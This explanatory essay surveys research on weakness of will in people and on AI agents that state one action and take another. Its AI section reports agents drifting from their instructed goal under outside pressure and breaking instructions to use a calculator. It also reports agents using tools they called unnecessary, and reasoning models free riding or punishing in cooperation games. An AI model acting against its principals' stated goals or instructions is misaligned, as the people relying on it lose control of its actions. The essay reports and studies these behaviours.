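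People can gain from trying even if they fail, and a low success rate can still be worth having. In the smoking study, 11% of smokers signed and 34% of those passed, or about 3.7% of everyone who got the offer. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. If it made no difference to smokers who turned it down, most of those who passed would probably have kept smoking without it.

### Contracts chosen by mistake

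All these studies take signing a contract as evidence that someone wants help with self-control. Carrera and colleagues tested that assumption with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a given number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it is the pressure to exercise. Yet 64% chose it when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12 and 32% when it required 16.

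The researchers then offered the reverse, a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if the member made *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted these conditional contracts. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Wanting to exercise more can explain the first choice but not the second. The researchers found no sign that people were confusing the two offers or not taking the questions seriously. They attribute the result to noise. People misjudge the value of an unfamiliar contract in either direction, they argue, so some sign by mistake. Social pressure could have had a similar effect.

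Some members first saw a record of their past visits and learned that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. Here too, awareness reduced demand, making these members less likely to choose a contract to exercise more. On average, members behaved as if β were 0.55 but expected to behave as if it were 0.84, so they knew they had a problem but thought it much smaller than it was.

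Being randomly assigned a 12-visit contract led members to make 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But the researchers estimate that people who chose a contract lost between $8 and $19 on average, depending on the number of visits, even after counting the benefit to their health. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going, then made more visits at the end than were worthwhile. A plain payment for each visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently, because it gives people a reason to go every day. These estimates depend on the β model and the value it assigns to exercise, but the finding that people sign contradictory contracts does not.

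### Willpower as something that runs out

Ego depletion, a popular psychological theory, explained weakness of will differently. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited store, so resisting one temptation leaves less for the next. In their 1998 experiment, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes instead gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who could eat chocolate or biscuits.

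A 2010 meta-analysis pooled 198 tests of whether using self-control on one task weakens it on the next, and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Groups of laboratories then repeated the work with methods they had registered in advance. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04, and in 2021, 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. A third project, with 12 laboratories and a different pair of tasks, found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10. These projects tested only short tasks, so they don't show that a long, hard day has no effect on self-control. But the large effect in the earlier literature was probably due mostly to selective publication and small samples.

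The failed replications leave less reason to share Sotala's expectation that a tireless mind would have a large advantage here. Researchers have also studied AI agents that state the right action but take another.

### Plans and small rewards

An easier remedy than a contract is an if-then plan, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. Ruth would decide, instead of resolving to finish the report, that if she comes back from lunch on Wednesday, then she will open it before anything else. Coming back from lunch is meant to prompt her to open the report, so that she has less to decide when the photographs look attractive.

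Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write an account of their Christmas Eve within two days of it. Of those who had decided when and where they would write, 71% did so, compared with 32% of the others. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 such tests found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations.

Effects in the field have been smaller. When a company invited its employees to free flu vaccinations, 33% of them came. Prompting employees to write down a date and time raised this by 4 percentage points. The economists behind the $80 contracts also asked gym members to plan the days and times of their visits, and found no effect on attendance. A plan may help most with a single act that people would otherwise forget, and less with one they remember but don't feel like doing, as in present bias.

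The largest comparison of remedies is a 2021 megastudy, an experiment that tests many methods on one population. Katherine Milkman and her colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to a control group or to one of 54 four-week programmes designed by 30 scientists. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective programme paid people a few cents extra for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges could not predict which programmes would do well.

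Only 8% of the programmes, or about four of the 54, still had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. The best programme's design does suit present bias, though, because it adds a small reward on the day when a person is tempted to stop going for good.

### How much of the gap closes

Most of these studies did not record how much people intended to do, so they can't show what share of the gap between intention and action they closed. In John's experiment, everyone wrote down a savings goal. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, and by the chosen date the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos at the bank. The offer of a locked account closed about 6% of that gap, and the offer of the instalment contract about 18%. These percentages are rough because they compare an average with a median and leave out money saved elsewhere.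 Counting people instead of pesos gives a similar result. About 27% of those offered the instalment contract signed it, and 45% of the signers finished their plan, so roughly one in eight people offered the contract did what they had set out to do.

Arrangements that require no decision on the day may do better. Ashraf and colleagues describe a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which American workers agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. They can leave at any time, but most don't, and participants' saving rose from 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. The workers had chosen to join, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Demand can also be low. In one study that John reviewed, only 5.5% of people agreed when offered automatic payment of their harvest earnings into a locked account.

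## AI agents that state the right action and take another

People need locks and contracts because the part of the mind that plans doesn't always control what they do. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* that AI systems could have the same problem for a similar reason. Living things first evolved fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Animals later evolved drives like hunger, along with the ability to plan how to satisfy them. Alexander's hunger is instinctive, for example, but he had to work out that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of cheese. He suggests that willpower is the planning part of the mind competing with older parts, and that the winner depends partly on which has earned more reward in the past.

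Training could build an AI in the same order. It would first produce reflexes, quick tricks that work for the task, and some of these might later develop into a part that plans. A new planner does worse than well-practised reflexes at most things, so the system would at first strongly favour the reflexes. With enough further training the planner should take over, but real systems may not get that much. Alexander expects weak-willed AI first and single-minded AI eventually. He says he doesn't know how true his story about people is.

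Language models learn in roughly this order, first to continue text and then, through reinforcement, to reason towards a result. If Alexander is right, an agent should sometimes work out the best action but take a more habitual one, and it should do so less often as its training in reasoning continues.

### Buttons and a rule for choosing between them

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for this mismatch in a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent faces a row of coloured buttons. Each gives a random reward around its own average, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. A button that has given high rewards so far will probably do so again, but an untested one might have a higher average.

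The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to decide. In a common version, each button gets the value

UCB value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. The agent presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns more about a button. Suppose an agent has made nine presses on three buttons.

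| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| Green | 3 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| Blue | 0 | – | unlimited | unlimited |

The rule picks blue. If blue gives a reward of only 0.1, blue's value becomes 0.1 + 2.15 = 2.25, which is still the highest, so the rule picks it again. If the reward is 0.1 again, blue's value drops to 1.65, below green's 1.76, and the rule returns to green.

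Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. In 87% of its answers, it calculated the highest value for the right button. Even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which in the example would be green.

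These two kinds of choice can differ only when the highest value belongs to an untried button, because otherwise the best tried button is also the best overall. So in every case counted in the 58%, the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed one it had already tried. Other results in the paper are consistent with this. In games with ten buttons, the 27B model tried only 6.5 of them on average, and after about ten presses it had nearly stopped trying new ones. When a program made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

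If one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, the smallest version, Gemma 2 2B, pressed it again in 96% of cases, even if its rewards had been low. The 27B model did so in 14%. Schmied and colleagues think this habit is left over from training on text. If so, it would be a reflex of the kind Alexander describes, learned before any training in how to choose.

The 2B and 9B versions both chose better after reinforcement learning that used the rewards from the buttons as the measure of success. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and when the record contained few repetitions, the share of copied presses fell from 70% to 35%. Giving the model an extra reward of 1 for each new button during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

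Alexander's account predicts a change in this direction, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the mismatch between calculation and choice in the 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. A model can explore more without following its own calculations more faithfully. When they trained the 2B model to imitate the UCB rule's choices, it did about as well as the rule even with no written reasoning, and so no stated judgment to follow.

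### Not knowing, and not acting on what one knows

In many tasks, a bad choice could also come from misreading the situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the two causes in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent must collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each step it sees the whole maze, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down.

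To estimate the model's beliefs about its situation, the researchers trained small programs called probes to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. To estimate its goals, they inferred the values that best explained its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is at A, where moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it is at B, where the values are reversed. If the agent's position were known, the best move would be worth 1. Given only the probabilities, the best move is left, worth 0.7 on average, but the agent moves right, which is worth 0.3. Its average loss is 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from uncertainty about its position and 0.4 from not choosing the best move given those probabilities. Okcu and colleagues call the second part the belief-action gap.

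They applied this to 3,194 decisions and compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer at once.

| Average value lost | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From not knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| From not acting on what it had | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by 43%, but the total loss fell by only 15% because the other part of the loss grew. Both parts depend on how accurate the measuring tools are. In states the probes had not met in training, they picked the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after it. What looks like a loss of knowledge may therefore mean only that the probes could no longer read the model's activity as well. The inferred values are also unreliable. Before reasoning, they predicted 29% of the model's moves in new states, while guessing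 among four moves would get 25%. If the researchers had largely failed to identify the model's values at that stage, part of the 0.467 is measurement error, and part of the later fall reflects better measurement.

Some of their other findings need fewer assumptions. In three cases the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They also repeatedly stopped the model as it reasoned and forced an answer, to track which move it preferred. The preference typically settled about halfway through. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preference came with a change in whether the model's reports about the maze were correct, so most of them had little to do with learning something new about the maze.

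The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its first choice had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 95% or more. This is hard to reconcile with a reflex that overrides reasoning, at least in a small maze.

### Seeing a shortage and ordering the wrong amount

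Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested newer models on a business problem in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and rising demand, drive the firm's costs, and the agent sees only their symptoms. Each week it must write down its reasons before its order goes through. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, and each unit the firm cannot supply costs the firm $20.

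Two programs set the scale. One follows a fixed ordering rule and ignores the symptoms. The other sees what the agent sees, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the order that does best across about 200 simulated futures. The agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of fixed rule − agent's cost) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of calculating program)

In one game the fixed rule cost $9,101, the calculating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, a ratio of 0.26. The table shows the results over fifty games.

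| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 248 of 283 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 250 of 283 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 246 of 283 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 237 of 283 | −0.23 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more than a rule that detected none. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models stated correct beliefs but failed to take the actions those beliefs called for. The comparison is imperfect because the calculating program had the exact probability of each kind of problem, while the models had only a description in words. This cannot explain the large differences among the models, since all four had the same description.

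The shortages that followed a correct diagnosis are harder to interpret. When a disruption lasted many weeks, the firm still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when the model correctly named a problem. But it ran out less often in weeks when the model missed the problem, because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

An agent can also identify a problem correctly and still plan badly for it. In one game Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the model ended the game with four weeks of empty shelves. Its decision followed from its reasoning, but the reasoning was bad, so this was poor planning rather than a failure to act on a plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during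 a two-week canal closure, when it ordered 80 more units with 117 already in transit and demand of about 20 a week. Ruth would make the same kind of mistake if she noticed that steel prices were rising and bought ten years' supply.

### Tools that an agent says it needs

Tool use allows a closer comparison between what an agent says and what it does. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks, such as looking up today's weather, needed a tool, while others, such as translation, did not. The researchers first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it use any, and then had it do the task with the choice of whether to use tools.

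On the 310 tasks that needed tools, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning named the right tools but failed to use them properly in 43.9% of cases. In 1.3%, it named the wrong tools but used the right ones. Overall, it named the right tools 42.6 percentage points more often than it used them properly. In the reasoning version, this gap was 2.0 points. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on judgments that were already correct. It does not always have this effect, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points.

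The result changed on tasks that needed no tool. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said that no tool was needed and then used one anyway in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for the version without reasoning. GPT-5 did this in 39%. Developers may have rewarded tool use so heavily that it has become a habit. If so, later training can create reflexes as well as the planning that is supposed to overcome them, which complicates Alexander's account.

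An agent that uses a tool it has called unnecessary may not be acting against its own judgment. Somebody who says she can add up a bill in her head may still use a calculator to be safe. The opposite case is also ambiguous. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses agents that do simple arithmetic themselves although their instructions require a calculator. Such an agent may consider the tool a waste of time, and would then be breaking a rule without acting against its own view of what is best.

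### Drift, collapse and inconsistency in long tasks

Sotala expected a machine to be free of boredom and fatigue, so failures that grow over a long task would be evidence against his view. Goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, may be one such failure. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues found that every agent they tested drifted more when a long task required it to adapt and its surroundings pushed it towards another goal.

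Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave later models the same simulated job. The agent runs an investment fund and must maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. No stock serves both goals. At each step,

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 20% of its money in the wrong stocks has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps of steady pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed close to zero.

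The researchers then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving away from it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In another test, the models took over after the fund's goal had changed from low emissions to profit. Most recognised the new goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the old environmental stocks, even though their instructions told them to use the whole budget.

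These agents stated the right goal but pursued it only in part, because a record of someone else's choices influenced them. This resembles the copying habit in Gemma 2 2B more than fatigue. Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once its prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held. Each test had ten runs, and results varied widely between them, so the finer comparisons between models are uncertain.

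There is less evidence on whether agents give up early. Deb and Krishnan describe two earlier tests that come close to measuring this. In Vending-Bench, agents ran a simulated vending machine over 2,000 messages, and their behaviour eventually stopped making sense, though not because their context windows were full. In RetailBench, only a few models kept a simulated supermarket going for 180 days. Either failure could look like giving up, but a shop can also fail while the agent running it is still trying.

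In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They divided a model's error into squared bias and variance, and defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In the example of the two offices pricing a roof, the North office, with a variance of 2 in a total error of 102, would have an incoherence of 2%, and the South office, whose error was all variance, would have 100%. They asked models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each question at least 30 times, and also tested them on programming tasks with tools.

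The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, a measure called incoherence. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers had markedly higher incoherence than the shorter half, though similar accuracy. Incoherence fell slightly when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a model erratic. A model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

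Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones. Incoherence can also rise when a model becomes less biased and less noisy. If squared bias falls from 60 to 20 and variance from 40 to 30, incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. Inconsistency between runs is not evidence of weak will, because a model that gives different answers may be doing what it judges best each time.

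### Whether any of this is akrasia

Gemma's button presses make the best case for akrasia in an AI agent, because they seem to meet Davidson's conditions. The model wrote that one button had the highest value and was able to press it, but pressed another in the same answer, with no new information in between. Like a tempted person's errors, its errors also leaned in one direction, towards buttons that had already given some reward.

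On the rival reading, Gemma carried out a procedure badly but didn't overrule its own judgment. It calculated the values because the prompt told it to, as a pupil might apply a formula she doesn't believe in. The formula also may not have been the best way to choose. In games with twenty buttons, 50 presses leave little time to profit from exploring, and the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the UCB rule did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short games. A preference for familiar buttons might be reasonable in a short game, and the model could have acted on it without writing it down.

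The gap may also have more to do with how the agent was built than with the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that turns a model's output into actions a "harness". A harness could read the values that Gemma calculated and press the button with the highest value itself. This would remove the mismatch without changing the model, which makes the mismatch look like a problem in how the calculation is connected to the action. But a fix outside the model doesn't show that the model had no weakness. An automatic transfer does the same for a person who can't bring herself to save, and we don't conclude from it that her will was strong.

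Philosophers call a person epistemically akratic if she believes something while judging that her evidence doesn't support it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model doesn't qualify merely because it gives conflicting answers to two different prompts. A model that drops an answer when a user objects doesn't qualify either, because it has given up the first belief. By that standard, the tool experiments are weak evidence of akrasia, because Li and colleagues asked about tools in one prompt and watched the model act in another. The three collisions with walls are also weak evidence. The objection doesn't apply to Gemma, which gave its calculation and its choice in a single answer.

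Probes can show that information is present in a model, but that information only counts as a judgment if it can guide action. Okcu and colleagues tested this by editing the model's internal activity at a place where they could read how settled its decision was. Pushing that activity towards a chosen move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activity entirely with activity from another decision made the model switch to that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases. None of the edits controlled the move reliably, so they don't establish that the model acts on the information the probes read.

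### Evidence that would separate the two readings

After Gemma's calculation, an experimenter could ask it which button is best to press now, given the presses that remain. If it answered "blue" and then pressed blue, the earlier mismatches came from a formula it had never endorsed. If it still pressed green after answering "blue", it would have gone against its own verdict, not just a formula.

That second result could still be a slip, so the experimenter should also vary the wrong button's rewards. For example, blue could stay untried, so that the rule always recommends it, while green's recent rewards rise from 0.2 to 0.9. If the rewards draw the model to green, it should press green more often as they rise. If the model is losing track of its result between the calculation and the press, green's rewards should make little difference, but moving the result to the line just before the choice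 should greatly reduce the wrong presses.

Another test, borrowed from the studies of commitment, would offer the agent a program before the game starts. The program would press whichever button the agent's own calculation favours, and an agent that expected to act against its calculation might accept. Some gym members signed contradictory contracts, so the experimenter would also have to offer a program that always presses the familiar button, because an agent that accepts both is just agreeing to whatever it is offered.

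Alexander's mechanism needs its own test, since akrasia could have other causes. Researchers would save copies of one model at many points during its reinforcement learning and measure how often each copy acts against its own stated judgment. He predicts that this mismatch will appear once the model can plan and then shrink as training continues. Comparing Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning gives only two data points, and the reasoning models that call tools right after stating they don't need them suggest that the mismatch may not always shrink.

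## The public goods game, played by people and by language models

An agent that always did what it judged best could still leave its group worse off, as Ruth and Daniel do when neither updates the price list. Economists study this failure in larger groups with the public goods game. Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide, without knowing what the others will do, how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, whether or not they contributed, so a player ends the round with

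payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total in the pot

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

A token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but returns 0.4 to the person who contributed it. Whatever the others do, she is 0.6 better off keeping it. If all four reason this way, they end with 20 each instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything.

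### Why contributions fall, and what restores them

People typically contribute about half of their tokens in the first round, and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used data from St. Gallen in Switzerland as a benchmark. In that data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds.

Many players are conditional cooperators, who give if others give. A single free rider is enough to make contributions in such a group fall, even when nobody else set out to free ride. Suppose three of four players give 10 tokens each in the first round and then match the average that the other three gave in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three players' contributions fall by a third each round, from 10 tokens each to 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0.

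In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players respond by punishing each other. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from somebody else. People punished others even though they never met the same person twice and so could not profit from the better behaviour that followed. In the last round without punishment, about 59% of players contributed nothing. In the last round with it, about 39% contributed everything and 78% gave at least 15 tokens.

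Punishing is itself a contribution to a public good, because everybody gains when a free rider reforms but only the punisher pays. People may still choose to join groups that allow it. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players chose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. About two thirds began in the group without sanctions, but by the end 93% had joined the group with them. Contributions there were close to the maximum, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

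Punishment does not work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that in some of them, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Punishing contributors was more common where people had less trust in the rule of law and weaker norms against acts like dodging taxes. Free riders may have been taking revenge on the people they suspected of punishing them.

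### Large groups and an Alpine village

Mancur Olson argued that large groups of self-interested people will not provide public goods without coercion, such as taxes, or a private reward for members, such as insurance that only a union's members can buy. His reason was that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a day spent clearing a shared drain costs a farmer £100 and brings £400 of benefit, spread equally over the farms it serves. With three farms, his own share is £133, so he clears the drain even if nobody helps. With five farms his share is £80, and with two hundred it is £2, so he would lose money by clearing it. Olson also expected the biggest member to provide the good for the others. If one farm gets half the benefit, worth £200, its owner will clear the drain alone.

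In this example, larger groups discourage contributions because each person's share of the benefit is smaller. Some goods aren't divided this way. A lighthouse, for example, serves the hundredth ship as well as the first. In 1994 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams held the return on each token at 0.3 and found that groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as well as groups of 4 and 10. Olson's conclusion should still hold for goods whose benefit is divided among the group, and for groups too large for anyone to notice who isn't contributing.

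The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed the wider claim that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government takes charge or somebody divides it into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that this claim treats the rules of the game as fixed, when the players can often change them. One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families own their fields privately but have shared the high summer pasture for centuries. Each herder has a reason to send too many cows there, because the herder gains the whole value of an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass.

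A village rule from 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. A family with hay for four cows cannot buy six more in spring to fatten on common grass. This caps the whole herd at what the valley's hay can support. The rule is easy to check, since the villagers count the cows as they send them up and use the same count to divide the summer's cheese. The official who fines offenders may keep half of each fine, which gives him a private reason to do a job that would otherwise be a public good. Outsiders who buy land in the village do not get grazing rights with it, and the citizens vote on the rules themselves.

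Ostrom found similar features in other commons that had lasted, including penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. She also described commons that failed. Her cases prove that communities can solve the problem without a government or private plots, but they don't show how often communities succeed, because she sought out long-lived commons. The communities were also mostly small and stable, with members who expected their children to use the same land.

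### Seven agents and a choice of institution

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Gürerk's experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. When all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token, so the incentive to free ride was stronger than in the four-player game.

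Every agent also received 20 extra tokens each round. In the group with sanctions, it could spend them to reward another member (each token spent gave that member 1) or to punish one (each token spent took away 3). Full cooperation without punishment therefore earned each agent 52 tokens a round, and universal free riding earned 40. Agents could see what the others had done in the last five rounds, under labels that changed every round. They could not talk to each other.

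The first four models in the table are ordinary ones, and the other five are reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
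| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Llama contributed about as much as Gürerk's human players, who averaged 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. The ordinary models maintained or increased their contributions without the threat of punishment that people seem to need.

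Of the reasoning models, o1-mini fits the paper's title best. Its contributions fell to zero as its agents left the group with sanctions. One agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave about 10 tokens whatever happened, which is limited cooperation but hardly free riding. At high effort it swung between extremes and earned less than agents who never contributed would have. From contributions alone, its agents would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5 tokens a round, but they ended up with 37. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 more from the target, so the agents must have spent between two and three tokens each on punishment every round.

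The table is weaker evidence against reasoning than the title suggests. All five reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference could be due to how OpenAI trained them. For o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run.

### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Two models played both with and without extended reasoning, which is a fairer test of reasoning's effect than comparing o1-mini with Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash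 cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Cooperation also did not consistently rise or fall in newer models. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative between GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) and GPT-5 Nano, while the cooperation rate of Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The figures for the largest models are rough because each model played each opponent only once. The opponents were simple fixed programs, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its overall rate depends as much on the opponents as on Claude.

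In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newer reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 also responded strongly to how they were treated over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Their choices depended mainly on whether their partner played generously or exploited them, and on what the researchers had told them about the partner's reputation, so they were not free riding on principle.

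The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. The newer models almost always cooperated. Older models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o, were less consistent, although even a purely selfish player should cooperate here. Their inconsistency casts doubt on whether they cooperated in other games because they understood the payoffs.

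Two studies had smaller open models play the four-player game itself. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that 8 of 11 models started within 10 percentage points of the human figure of half. Over ten rounds, only one model lowered its contributions, as people tend to, while seven raised theirs and three held steady. Contributions from Teo's Qwen 2.5 models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters, also held steady or rose slightly.

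Teo's results suggest why. When told what the others would contribute on average, the largest model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token of theirs, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. This rule makes cooperation decline in human groups, but a group of the model's copies contained no committed free rider to start the decline. Teo instead proposes that models recall a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and then stick to it. The largest model contributed more when told that the game had no fixed end, but it did not hold back in a round labelled as the last, whereas people hold back somewhat.

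Punishment restores cooperation among people, but it did not increase cooperation among Teo's models. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, it reduced final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Some models were already contributing nearly everything and had little room to contribute more, but that doesn't explain the falls. Teo found that models punished contributors, as players did in some of Herrmann's cities.

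### From a fishery to agents that write laws

Players add to a common stock in the public goods game, but take from one in a fishery. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody can catch anything after that.

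Few of the 2024 models kept the fish population from collapsing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of fishing. This is a different fault from o1-mini's. An agent that empties the lake in its first month loses 100 tons of its own future catch. That is bad planning even for a selfish agent, so better reasoning ought to help.

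Piatti and colleagues found that agents did better when prompted to ask what would happen if everyone fished the way they themselves planned to. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds that question into a learning program, which chooses a single action for all five agents. Each agent catches the full 120 tons. The method removes the temptation to free ride because no agent can consider taking more while the others hold back. But a sixth fisher who did not use the method could take advantage of the other five.

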